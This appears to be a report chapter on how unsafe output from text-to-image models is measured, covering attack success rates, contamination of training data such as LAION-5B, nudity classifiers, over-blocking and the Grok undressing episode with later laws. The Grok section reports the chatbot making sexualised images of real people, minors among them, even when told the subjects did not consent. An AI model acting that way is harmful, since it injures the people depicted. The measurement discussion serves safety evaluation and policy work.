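Studies of adversarial prompts usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, but researchers differ over what counts as one attack and what counts as success. Jin and colleagues also report a bypass rate, the share of prompts that get past both checks regardless of the image produced. Using the bypass rate to measure leaks can greatly overestimate them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one method had a bypass rate of 57%, about seven times its attack success rate of 8.25%, and people who inspected the images confirmed 8%.

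An example with invented numbers shows how much the attack success rate can change while the model and its safeguards stay the same. Suppose a tester has 200 forbidden requests and a method for disguising them. For 100 of the requests, the disguised prompt produces a disallowed picture 20% of the time, and for the other 100, only 2% of the time. If the tester generates one picture per prompt and every picture is judged correctly, the tester can expect 20 + 2 = 22 successes, a rate of 11%.

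Now the tester makes several pictures per prompt with different seeds, and counts the prompt as a success if any of them is disallowed. If each picture has an independent chance $p$ of being disallowed, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With ten attempts, this chance is 89% for the first group of requests and 18% for the second, so the overall rate rises to 54%. The table also shows the effects of dropping the difficult requests and using an imperfect judge.

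| Starting prompts and judge | One picture per prompt | Ten pictures per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 requests, perfect judge | 11% | 54% |
| Only the 100 easier requests, perfect judge | 20% | 89% |
| All 200, judge misses half of the disallowed pictures | 5.5% | 37% |
| All 200, judge also flags 5% of the allowed pictures | 15% | 72% |

False alarms inflate the score more as the number of pictures per prompt grows. With the judge in the last row and ten pictures per prompt, a model that never produced a disallowed picture would still score about 40%.

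Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which AI system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparing attack success rates that measure different things or measure them badly.

The starting prompts are one source of confusion. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel the I2P prompts, the annotators considered 36% of them safe or irrelevant and put another 35% under copyright, a category that I2P didn't have. They labelled only 2.6% as sexual. I2P can still be used to measure how often a model produces unsafe images, because these labels describe the prompts and not the pictures. But all 4,703 prompts are the wrong denominator for measuring how often forbidden requests succeed.

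The measured success rate of adversarial prompts can depend heavily on which classifier checks the images. Quaye and colleagues had language models write new prompts from a human example, a description of a strategy, or both. According to NudeNet, the prompts written from a strategy alone had the highest success rate, at 51%, and those written from both had the lowest, at 31%. The Stable Diffusion checker reversed that order, with 1.5% for the prompts written from a strategy alone and 36% for those written from both.

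Quaye and colleagues' comparison with human prompts has a further flaw. They scored all the images that the models generated from the new prompts, but for the human prompts they scored only images that Nibbler participants had already picked out as unsafe. The three judges flagged between 15% and 41% of these hand-picked images. These rates measure how often the judges agreed with the participants, so they can't be used to estimate how often the human prompts produce unsafe images.

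## How training data lead to unsafe images

An adversarial prompt works only if the model can draw what the prompt describes, an ability it gets from training. The training images usually come from the web, and the unsafe ones among them partly explain the model's unsafe output. In a controlled experiment from 2026, models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe images, but a model trained without any of the images that the researchers' classifier flagged still produced many.

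### How LAION built its dataset

The best-documented web collection is LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022 and the developers of Stable Diffusion used. It lists 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption, and users download the images themselves. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) say they wanted to give outside researchers something comparable to the private collections of large companies, and they recommend it for academic research only.

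They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent snapshots each cover around 3 billion pages. Their software extracted the images that came with alt text, a short description that a website's author can add for people who can't see the picture. It discarded captions of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. It then used CLIP to convert each image and caption into embeddings, and scored how similar the two were. English pairs had to score at least 0.28 and all others at least 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion candidate pairs.

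The CLIP score measures whether a caption fits its picture, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption passes as easily as any other accurately captioned image. LAION tried to filter out illegal content but deliberately kept legal images that people might find offensive, so that researchers could study them. A separate classifier gave each image a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be pornographic or sexualised, and LAION published these scores so that users could filter the images themselves.

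*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement of the dataset, reports that 2.9% of the images in the English part of the collection, or about 67 million, scored above 0.5 on the classifier for unsafe images. The classifier was right 96% of the time on a balanced test set of 3,000 images. If it made no false alarms but missed one unsafe image in twenty, about 3.5 million unsafe images would remain in the English part after filtering. Beaumont nevertheless expected the scores to give users confidence that a model trained on the data would not produce "unexpectedly unsafe images".

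Schramowski and colleagues report that the developers of the first Stable Diffusion left the flagged images in and trained the model on the whole English part of the LAION data, then on subsets chosen for high resolution and attractive appearance. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that a spokesperson for Stability AI, the company behind the model, later said it had filtered the LAION data before training. That statement fits Stable Diffusion 2.0 but not Schramowski and colleagues' account of the first version.

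### What the audits found

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) used LAION's search page to look up ordinary words in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B with 414 million image-text pairs. Searches for "Asian", "Latina", "aunty" and even "big" returned images from pornographic websites, and some results showed rape.

The search page used CLIP to choose its results, so these might have been partly due to CLIP. A direct search of the captions, without CLIP, found the word "desi", a term for people of South Asian origin, in 34,516 of them. In 34% of these cases, the caption or web address also contained a word such as "porn" or "sex". LAION had labelled 79% of those images as unlikely to be unsafe.

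These figures are rough. The list of suspicious words included "hot", which also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel", so 34% may be much too high unless the search matched only whole words. The pornographic search results are stronger evidence because the researchers saw the images. LAION improved its classifier for LAION-5B partly in response to this audit.

A second audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The classifier flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-5B captions, so the larger collection had a higher proportion of hateful captions. One possible reason is that LAION had lowered the CLIP threshold for English pairs from 0.30 to 0.28. The classifier was probably oversensitive, since it gave a partisan headline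 about immigration and taxes a 90% probability of being hateful. But the same classifier scored both collections, so the comparison is more reliable than either percentage.

Birhane and colleagues also found that filtering the images doesn't remove all the hateful captions. Among images that LAION's classifier considered safe, 0.24% had captions that were probably hateful, and some harmless pictures came with text about sexual violence against women. This matters for image generators because they learn from the pairing of words and pictures. (The English part also contained about 700 million duplicates, which make memorisation more likely.)

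*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to known images of child sexual abuse. Software compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the images with lists kept by child-protection organisations, so the researchers did not have to view the material (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

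LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) explains that LAION removed 2,236 links using hashes from its partner organisations. These included the 1,008 that Thiel had identified, and many of the rest probably no longer worked. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, but hashes can only identify material that someone has already catalogued.

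The new release has about 5.5 billion pairs. Its stricter version also leaves out 176 million images, about 3% of the original collection, to remove most of the sexual content. The clean-up couldn't change models that were already trained, or copies of the old list that people had already downloaded.

### The link between data and output

Dataset audits alone don't show how training data affect a model's output. Schramowski and colleagues examined both for the phrase "japanese body". Of the 100 images in the English part of LAION-5B that CLIP placed closest to the phrase, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for 50 countries. When they gave Stable Diffusion the same phrase as a prompt, over 75% of its images contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across the 50 countries.

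The similar pattern suggests that the model picked up the association from its training data. But CLIP selected the images from the dataset and also served as Stable Diffusion's text encoder. If CLIP itself links "japanese" with nudity, that could have raised both figures. The comparison also can't show how much nudity would remain if the developers had filtered the data. Measuring that requires training the same model several times on different data, which is expensive.

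### The same model at four levels of contamination

Friedrich and colleagues ran this experiment in 2026 with PRX, a model with 1.2 billion weights from a family closely related to diffusion models. They kept its text encoder, T5-Gemma, fixed throughout. They trained every main model for 100,000 steps with 256 images per step and kept all other settings the same.

The training images came from three public collections of AI-generated pictures, made with FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images (1.2%) as unsafe, and the two largest groups were images of weapons or drugs and images of nudity. Friedrich and colleagues trained one model on the whole collection and another without the flagged images. They then raised the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6% by adding copies of the same 96,000 images, which made unsafe images more frequent in the training data but no more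 varied.

Each model then generated images from the researchers' 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts loosely called "adversarial", which belong to nine unsafe categories but didn't have to get past a filter. Some of these prompts came from sites such as civitai.com, but the paper doesn't explain where the rest came from. The researchers used LlavaGuard to assess the images.

| Contamination | Unsafe rate, all prompts | Unsafe rate, harmless prompts | Unsafe rate, prompts in unsafe categories |
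|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

More contamination led to more unsafe output, although the last increase, from 5% to 9.6%, added less than one percentage point. The whole effect came from prompts in unsafe categories. On harmless prompts, the unsafe rate stayed near 1% at every contamination level, and most of that may be the judge's false alarms. But with only 1,000 harmless prompts, the test could easily miss a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point, which would matter to a service that produces millions of images a day.

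Training the same model with a different random seed can also change its unsafe rate, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment at 0% and 1.2% contamination. They trained five models at each level and generated images from every model with five seeds. The unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% at 0% contamination and from 20.6% to 22.9% at 1.2%.

The two ranges don't overlap, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, a gap of about 4 points, but if each training run counts as one observation, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 to over 6 points. The published results also seem to contain a copying error, because the first row and the first column of figures are identical for both conditions.

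### Proportion or number of unsafe images

A developer who enlarges a dataset tenfold will probably collect about ten times as many unsafe images. Whether this makes the model worse depends on whether the number or the proportion of unsafe images matters. Friedrich and colleagues included the same 96,000 unsafe images in the full dataset of 7.94 million images and in a collection of 1 million, where they made up 9.6% of the images. The unsafe rate was 20.6% with the full dataset and 26.2% with the smaller one.

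Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model on a random 1 million images, of which 1.2%, or about 12,000, were unsafe, the same proportion as in the full collection. Its unsafe rate was 21.5%, not significantly different from that of the model trained on the full collection. The proportion of unsafe images therefore mattered much more than their number. This pattern did not hold at 100,000 images, where the rate was 23.5% despite the same proportion of unsafe images. The researchers suspect that such a small collection lacked variety.

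The length of training helps to explain these results. Each model processed 25.6 million images, many of them more than once, whatever the size of its collection. About 310,000 of these were unsafe at 1.2% contamination and about 2.5 million at 9.6%, so models with a higher proportion of unsafe images also processed such images more often during training.

To separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images in the training data from the effect of their number, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long as usual. The share of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. A model trained for the usual time on data with 1.2% unsafe images had processed the same number of unsafe images, and 20.0% of its outputs were unsafe.

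This suggests that the proportion itself matters. But the difference between 18.8% and 20.0% is small, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and there was only one training run at 0.6%. The evidence that proportion matters when training length is fixed is much stronger than the evidence that repeated exposure doesn't matter.

Filtering barely affected image quality. FID, a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, was 27.9 for the model trained on the whole collection and 28.1 for the one trained on the filtered collection (lower is better). Scores for how well images matched their prompts and how much people would like them also barely changed.

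This is good news for developers, but not very surprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the images. The researchers measured quality with captions of everyday scenes, so they couldn't tell whether the filtered model had become worse at, for example, medical illustrations or classical nudes.

### The claim of 17-fold amplification

Friedrich and colleagues report that a model trained on a collection with 1.2% unsafe images had an unsafe rate of 20.6%, which they describe as a 17-fold amplification. The ratio is correct but misleading, because the model trained without any flagged images already had an unsafe rate of 16.6%. The unsafe images therefore account for only about 4 of the 20.6 points, or 3.3 times their 1.2% share of the collection.

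Even that factor depends on the choice of test prompts. The unsafe rate was 0.9% with harmless prompts alone, lower than the contamination rate of the training data. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, it would have been about 11.9%, and the original calculation would have given a tenfold amplification.

The benefit of filtering also depends on the starting point. Friedrich and colleagues write that filtering lowers the unsafe rate on prompts in unsafe categories by about 10 points, from 28.2% to 18.3%. The 28.2% comes from the model with 5% contamination, which they created by adding copies. Filtering the original collection lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth.

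They summarised the relationship between contamination and output with a curve:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

Here $p$ is the contamination and $q(p)$ the predicted unsafe rate, both in per cent. The fraction rises from 0 towards 1 as contamination increases, so contamination can add at most 10.6 percentage points. At 1.2% contamination, the fraction is exactly one half. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that uncurated web data already produce half of the maximum effect of contamination.

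The data don't support such a precise conclusion. The 1.2% is the contamination of a collection of AI-generated pictures, not of the web. The curve has four adjustable numbers and was fitted to seven models that cover only four levels of contamination, so a close fit is weak evidence that its shape is right. At 1.2% it predicts 21.9%, which is the average rate of the three models trained at that level. One of those is the model trained on only 100,000 images, whose rate was unusually high.

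Inserting LAION's 2.9% into the formula would not reliably predict how a model trained on LAION-5B would behave, because LAION used a different classifier, aimed mainly at sexual content, and a model trained on real photographs may follow a different curve.

### Why a model trained on filtered data still produces unsafe images

The unsafe rate of 16.6% at zero contamination may be due to many unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed and left in the training data. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by removing every image that any of their four judges flagged, another 14.7% of the collection. The new model had an unsafe rate of 13.6%. Individual models in repeats of the ordinary 0% condition had average rates from 14.5% to 19.3%, so some or all of this drop may be due to chance. Missed images could explain at most a small part of the 16.6%.

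AI-generated training images might also have caused the problem, so the researchers trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, again after removing those that LlavaGuard flagged. This model had an unsafe rate of 23.1%, the highest of any model trained on filtered data before fine-tuning. It is unclear why the rate rose, because the photographs also differed from the synthetic images in number, captions and subject matter. But the result shows that models trained on real photographs can also produce unsafe images at zero contamination.

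For a model that used CLIP as its text encoder, switching to a safer encoder was slightly more effective than filtering the training images, and doing both worked best. The encoder had learned the meanings of words from separate data, which the researchers could not filter. They trained the model again with ordinary CLIP and with SafeCLIP, a version retrained to unlearn unsafe content. With unfiltered images, the unsafe rate was 18.5% for CLIP and 13.0% for SafeCLIP. With filtered images, the rates were 14.7% and 9.6%, a reduction of about a third. (Friedrich and colleagues report 42%, but they compare SafeCLIP with T5-Gemma, which has a different design.)

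Friedrich and colleagues also tried a simple way to remove unsafe meaning from the T5-Gemma encoder's output. They took the difference between the average text embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones as an "unsafe direction", then removed that direction from the embeddings during generation. Removing this single direction did not measurably reduce the unsafe rate, which went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error.

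The researchers infer from these results that the model composes unsafe images from safe parts. An image generator can draw an astronaut on a horse without having been trained on such a picture, because it has been trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses. In the same way, a model trained on separate harmless pictures of people, kitchen knives and red paint may be able to draw a stabbing. If this is right, a developer can't eliminate unsafe output by filtering the training data unless the filter also removes a great many harmless pictures.

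Composition is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Friedrich and colleagues ruled out some alternatives but did not trace any unsafe image back to its parts. A direct test would be to train a model on pictures of people and pictures of knives, but none with both, and then ask it for a person holding a knife. Composition may also explain some kinds of content better than others, because nudity and sexual content increased clearly with contamination while self-harm and hate did not.

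Some of the flagged images may also not be unsafe. The 0% model's unsafe rate was 33.5% a quarter of the way through training and 15.6% at the end. A partly trained model is unlikely to be better at composing violent scenes than a finished one, so the judge was probably reacting to malformed pictures. In a later test, Friedrich and colleagues noticed that visual artifacts can trigger LlavaGuard. In Leng and colleagues' study, a different judge made the opposite mistake and labelled damaged images as safe. The finished models draw much better, and the judge flagged only about 1% of their images from harmless prompts. Still, people would need to look at the flagged images to find out how many of the 16.6% are actually unsafe.

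Model size made little difference. A version of PRX with three times as many weights had an unsafe rate of 16.3% with filtered data and 19.7% with unfiltered data. Both versions have the same design, so these results may not apply to models with other designs.

### Fine-tuning on safe images

After the main training, developers usually train the model further on a smaller set of carefully chosen pictures to make its output more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues imitated this stage by fine-tuning models on safe images, using Alchemist, a public collection of about 3,000 pictures. This raised the unsafe rate of every model.

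| Contamination in the main training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The cleanest of these four models lost the most. Friedrich and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models narrowed only from 9.8 to 6.9 points, so much of the benefit of clean data survived. But a developer would normally choose between filtering a collection and leaving it as it is. The first two rows represent that choice, and the gap between them shrank from 4 points to 1.3, which is small enough that it could easily come from the random seed.

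Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the cause is a gain in realism, which may also explain the higher rates of newer models, but they did not test this separately. Another possible cause was the length of the fine-tuning. The 20,000 steps amounted to about 1,600 passes through the tiny collection, enough to damage a model. When they later tried the same schedule on the SafeCLIP model, using different hardware, the images deteriorated into artifacts that the judge flagged.

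When the experiment was repeated with only 1,000 fine-tuning steps, the unsafe rate of the filtered T5-Gemma model again rose by 8.7 points, from 15.8% to 24.5%, so the long schedule is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase. The SafeCLIP model remained safer, but its unsafe rate doubled from 9.2% to 18.6%. A developer who measures only before fine-tuning may therefore badly underestimate the final model's unsafe rate, even if all the fine-tuning images are harmless.

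## Nudity and sexual content

The same nudity detector can flag a marble Venus, a pornographic scene and a faked nude of a real schoolteacher. The first would be acceptable in a museum, the second is legal for adults in many countries, and sharing the third can be a crime. A single unsafe rate for "nudity" counts all three together, so it helps to separate five kinds of image. The people in the first three rows are imaginary adults.

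| Kind of picture | Example | Who forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | A life-drawing model | Mostly the provider, through its own policy |
| Sexual content | An explicit sex scene | Mostly the provider, though some countries ban pornography |
| Sexualised depiction without nudity | A pin-up pose in underwear | Mostly the provider |
| Intimate image of a real person without consent | A holiday photo altered to remove someone's clothes | The criminal law in a growing number of countries |
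| Sexual image of a minor | A sexualised picture made from a child's photo | The criminal law almost everywhere |

Providers can set their own rules for the first three kinds, but none can allow the last. Age is particularly difficult to assess because an invented person has no real age, so a moderator can only judge how old the figure looks. A cautious provider will refuse sexual images of anyone who might be taken for a minor.

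### Art, medicine and breastfeeding

A nudity detector's results depend heavily on which body parts it counts. A detector that counts only exposed genitals, as in the tests by Schramowski and colleagues, allows a picture of a woman breastfeeding and a guide to checking for breast cancer. A detector that also counts bare breasts blocks both, and either detector blocks a textbook drawing of the genitals.

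The choice of which body parts count as nudity can change a result greatly. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports tests of FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model, on two sets of prompts designed to bring out nudity. NudeNet flagged 80 of 107 images (75%) from one set and 96 of 272 (35%) from the other. Nearly all of the flagged images showed breasts or buttocks, and the detector found genitals in only one. Counting only genitals would have lowered the rates to about 1% and zero.

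Written policies have trouble with the same cases. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image filter with a class for sexual pictures that don't show exposed genitals or explicit acts. The class includes kissing, very small swimsuits, and people bathing naked in a hot spring if the water is clear. A policy like this puts a travel picture of a Japanese bath in the same class as a bondage scene.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reprints an automated judge's verdict on a generated picture of a nude white statue. The judge correctly identified the statue and noted its visible breasts and buttocks, then declared a violation of the policy on nudity and sexual content, making no exception for art.

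### Nudity that nobody asked for

Early versions of Stable Diffusion often produced sexual images from prompts that didn't plainly request them. On the sexual prompts in I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average unsafe rate of 35%, but the rate was much higher for some prompts. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that someone who tried 25 of the sexual prompts could expect at least one to produce a batch in which 91% of the images were inappropriate.

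When the same team combined the word "body" with the nationality of each of 50 countries, 35% of the images contained explicit nudity. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They generated 100 images for each of the 50 largest economies, and NudeNet flagged 74.18% of them as nude.

The second figure doesn't mean that the problem had doubled, because Kim and colleagues used the classifier's general "unsafe" score instead of counting only exposed genitals. They set the cut-off at 0.7 because the classifier raised so many false alarms, and even then they found that few of the images it flagged from their own repaired model were actually unsafe. The lists of countries probably differed too, as did the wording of the prompts ("Japan body" versus "Japanese body").

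The word "body" is not entirely neutral either. Schramowski and colleagues chose it because it is ambiguous, and they expected some lightly dressed people in pictures comparing body types. But neither phrase specified nudity, and a user in 2022 or 2023 would have had little reason to expect so much of it.

More recent work suggests that trying to make pictures more attractive can also sexualise them. Developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which images people will prefer, to choose training data, fine-tune a generator or pick the best of several outputs. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested which images these models score highly. They took everyday prompts, such as a photo of a woman holding a phone, and adjusted the starting noise to raise the finished picture's score, leaving the generator's weights unchanged.

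Using a popular reward model called PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier labelled unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Women also lost more clothing than men did, and some were shown naked. PickScore was trained on choices that anonymous visitors to a website made between generated pictures, so it may reflect what those visitors liked to look at.

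The classifier had four levels, from "neutral" to "high", and Abdel Magid and colleagues counted every image rated above neutral. Many of the affected pictures may therefore have been only mildly suggestive. The researchers also tested only one way of using a reward model, on three generators that make an image in a single step. The size of the effect in a commercial product is unknown, but a company that chooses images by popularity has good reason to check for it.

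In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of images generated from beauty-related prompts, human raters also saw at least some unrequested nudity or sexualisation in 22% of the images. Images from negatively worded prompts got more "not safe for work" ratings than others, whatever the person's gender. It isn't clear why.

### Open requests to downloaded models

Many other studies simply asked for disallowed pictures. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and others, 2023), an early example, ran four sets of prompts through four models. About 15% of the images were unsafe, and Stable Diffusion had the highest rate, at about 19%. These figures combine sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, and one prompt set was harmless, so they aren't nudity rates.

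The audit most relevant to ordinary users of open-weight models is Schneider and Hagendorff's *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024). They tested the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models from Hugging Face and the five most downloaded from Civitai, two sites where people share models. Of their 50 prompts, 30 asked for naked men, naked women or sexual acts, and the rest asked for violence or for compromising pictures of public figures. They ran every prompt 20 times per model with different seeds, which produced 24,000 images, and used a commercial moderation service to judge them.

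None of the models refused a prompt. On average, 35.5% of a model's images were safe, ranging from 18.4% for Epic Realism, a fine-tuned model from Civitai, to 55.1% for Stable Diffusion 3. As a group, the Civitai models produced a smaller share of safe images than the others.

The lack of refusals is not very surprising, because a diffusion model without outside filters turns any prompt into some kind of picture, whereas a language model can reply that it won't help. No safeguard was in place for these images to get past. They show what someone could get in 2024 by downloading a popular model and asking plainly, which is a large part of what a policymaker would want to know.

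The best comparison of more recent models is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested eight open-weight models with plainly worded prompts. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of its two images was risky.

| Model | Explicit pornography | Borderline pornography |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6% | 92.3% |
| PixArt-α | 20.8% | 59.5% |
| SDXL | 70.7% | 66.3% |
| FLUX.1 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
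| CogView4 | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4% | 88.3% |
| Janus Pro | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| HiDream | 78.1% | 88.4% |

The models are listed roughly from least to most capable. Janus Pro is a multimodal language model, not a diffusion model. Across all 14 kinds of risky content, the more capable models tended to do worse, but explicit pornography is an exception. The oldest model does worst on it, and HiDream, the most capable, does better than FLUX.1. The scores of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 are probably somewhat inflated, since Zhang and colleagues used both to select the prompts.

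PixArt-α stands out because its pictures were often much tamer than the prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers built some restriction into the weights, though training data with little pornography could have had the same effect. The protection was narrow, because the model produced risky images for 92.8% of the prompts about weapons and conflict.

A model's resistance to direct requests for pornography may also be fragile. When Abdel Magid and colleagues combined PickScore with a faster version of PixArt-α, the unsafe rate rose by 25 points, the largest increase in their study. Such a model can evidently still generate nude people when another part of the system rewards nudity.

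### Whose bodies the models draw

The prompts in the 2024 audit didn't mention race, but the people in the nude and sexual images were mostly white or Asian. An automated classifier labelled 41.1% of them as white and 7.9% as Black. About a quarter of the people in pictures of gang violence were Black. Schneider and Hagendorff attribute these patterns to the training data, which is a likely explanation, though they didn't examine any of that data.

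Schramowski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested nationalities, even though one team requested nudity and the other did not. European, Asian and Oceanian nationalities led to nudity far more often than African or American ones. Race classifiers are unreliable, especially on generated faces, so the exact percentages in the audit deserve little weight, but the gap between 41% and 8% is too wide for classifier error alone to explain.

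The models also depicted naked women much more completely and accurately than naked men. Of the images of naked men, 54% were cropped at the waist, while only 18% of the images of naked women hid or left out the genitals. Some of the men had female genitals or a mixture of male and female genitals. Schneider and Hagendorff infer that the training data contained many more naked women than naked men, which seems the best explanation. This imbalance is unfair, and it would also make such a model useless for illustrating a urology textbook.

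The audit also gives average rates of 30.6% for male nudity and 69.4% for female nudity. These add up to 100%, so they may be each sex's share of the flagged nudes rather than separate rates of unsafe output. Even if they are separate rates, much of the difference could come from cropping, since an image of a man from the waist up contains little that the judge would flag.

Newer systems differ in which gender they depict more often in response to sexual prompts. Leng and colleagues wrote ten such prompts that didn't specify gender and gave them to five multimodal language models, one of which couldn't draw explicit images. Two people labelled the gender of the figures. Women made up 80% of the figures from Bagel, 63% from VILA-U and 56% from Janus, but only 18% from Janus Pro.

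With ten images per prompt, the result for Janus is too close to half to mean much. Janus Pro, a closely related model, surprisingly leans strongly towards men. The skew towards women is therefore common but not inevitable, and a change in training can apparently reverse it.

### When safeguards block too much

A safeguard also fails when it blocks pictures that the rules allow. This is easy to overlook because most studies report only the unsafe rate, which doesn't count wrongly blocked pictures.

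Even an accurate filter can block more allowed pictures than forbidden ones. Suppose that users of a service request 100,000 images and that 1,000 of them break its rules on sexual content. A filter that catches 90% of the forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 2% of the others will block 900 of the first kind and 1,980 of the second. More than two thirds of the blocked pictures would be perfectly acceptable. (The numbers are invented, but 2% is generous compared with the roughly 9% for Schramowski and colleagues' judges.)

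False alarms affect some users more than others. Someone who generates landscapes will hardly notice the filter, but a midwife preparing a leaflet on breastfeeding, a surgeon explaining a mastectomy or a student of classical sculpture may run into it every day.

Some safeguards change the picture with no notice to the user. At medium strength, the safety guidance of Schramowski and colleagues tended to put a naked figure in a bikini, and at higher strengths in something like a dress. This change is harmless in a fantasy portrait but makes a medical illustration wrong. The researchers recognised that the technique could also be used for hidden censorship, and they urged anyone who used it to state openly what it suppressed.

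Over-blocking can also weaken safety. People who keep losing legitimate pictures to a filter have a reason to switch it off, and on an open-weight model they can. Doing so also removes the block on forbidden pictures. A useful test of a nudity safeguard would therefore include anatomical drawings and pictures of statues and nursing mothers, and count how many the safeguard leaves intact.

### The Grok episode

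Just before Christmas 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on the platform. Some used it to remove part or all of people's clothing without their consent, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian version of a report by the news agency AFP.

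Children were among the victims. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users needed only a photo and a few words to make images of them undressed or in sexualised positions. She cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which counted at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. That count is not a legal finding about each image, but even a small fraction of it would be appalling.

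X first responded publicly by putting the responsibility on users. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation the same month. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

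In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform despite promises by xAI, the company that makes Grok. Channel NewsAsia's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* recounts that Reuters found Grok would produce sexualised images of people even after users had told it that the subjects did not consent. By October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped people in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornography on the separate Grok service.

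Most of this was compliance with plain requests, made in a few ordinary words and with very few safeguards to bypass. The Reuters test is the clearest evidence, because Grok complied even when told that the subject had not consented, which makes a request easier to recognise as forbidden. Some users may have relied on euphemisms, especially after the company tightened its rules, but the button worked without them. The later images count as leaks because the company had promised to prevent them, though they needed no adversarial prompt.

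The episode also makes one of the more reassuring findings of the 2024 audit out of date. Schneider and Hagendorff, who gave the models only text, judged that hardly any of their pictures of celebrities could do harm, because the faces were unrecognisable or the scenes unrealistic. An editing tool takes the face from the user's photo, so the model doesn't need to have learned what the victim looks like, and the victim can be a classmate as easily as a film star. Tests that use only written prompts can't measure this risk, which exists whether or not the tool uses a diffusion model.

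### The law on intimate images

Sexual images of minors were illegal long before Grok, and in the EU, Britain and the United States the law also covers images made by altering a photo of a real child. Laws on images of wholly invented children vary more between countries. Much of the law covering images of adults is new.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudifier" systems. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes these as tools that generate or alter sexually explicit images so that they appear to show an identifiable real person who has not consented. The ban prohibits companies from putting such systems on the EU market and also covers their use there. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from these tools. Such requests can lead to investigations but don't imply that a company has broken the law.

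The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

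The American law takes effect when someone publishes a picture, while the EU ban targets the tool and so can also apply to pictures that nobody posts. The EU ban may still not cover a photo of a colleague altered to show her in her underwear, which may humiliate her as much as a nude would but which a court might not consider sexually explicit. It is also hard to catch a person who runs an open-weight model at home.

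Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or better enforcement of existing ones, and enforcement has been slow. In October, nine months after opening its investigation of X, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether the company had met its duties. It had not yet issued a provisional decision.

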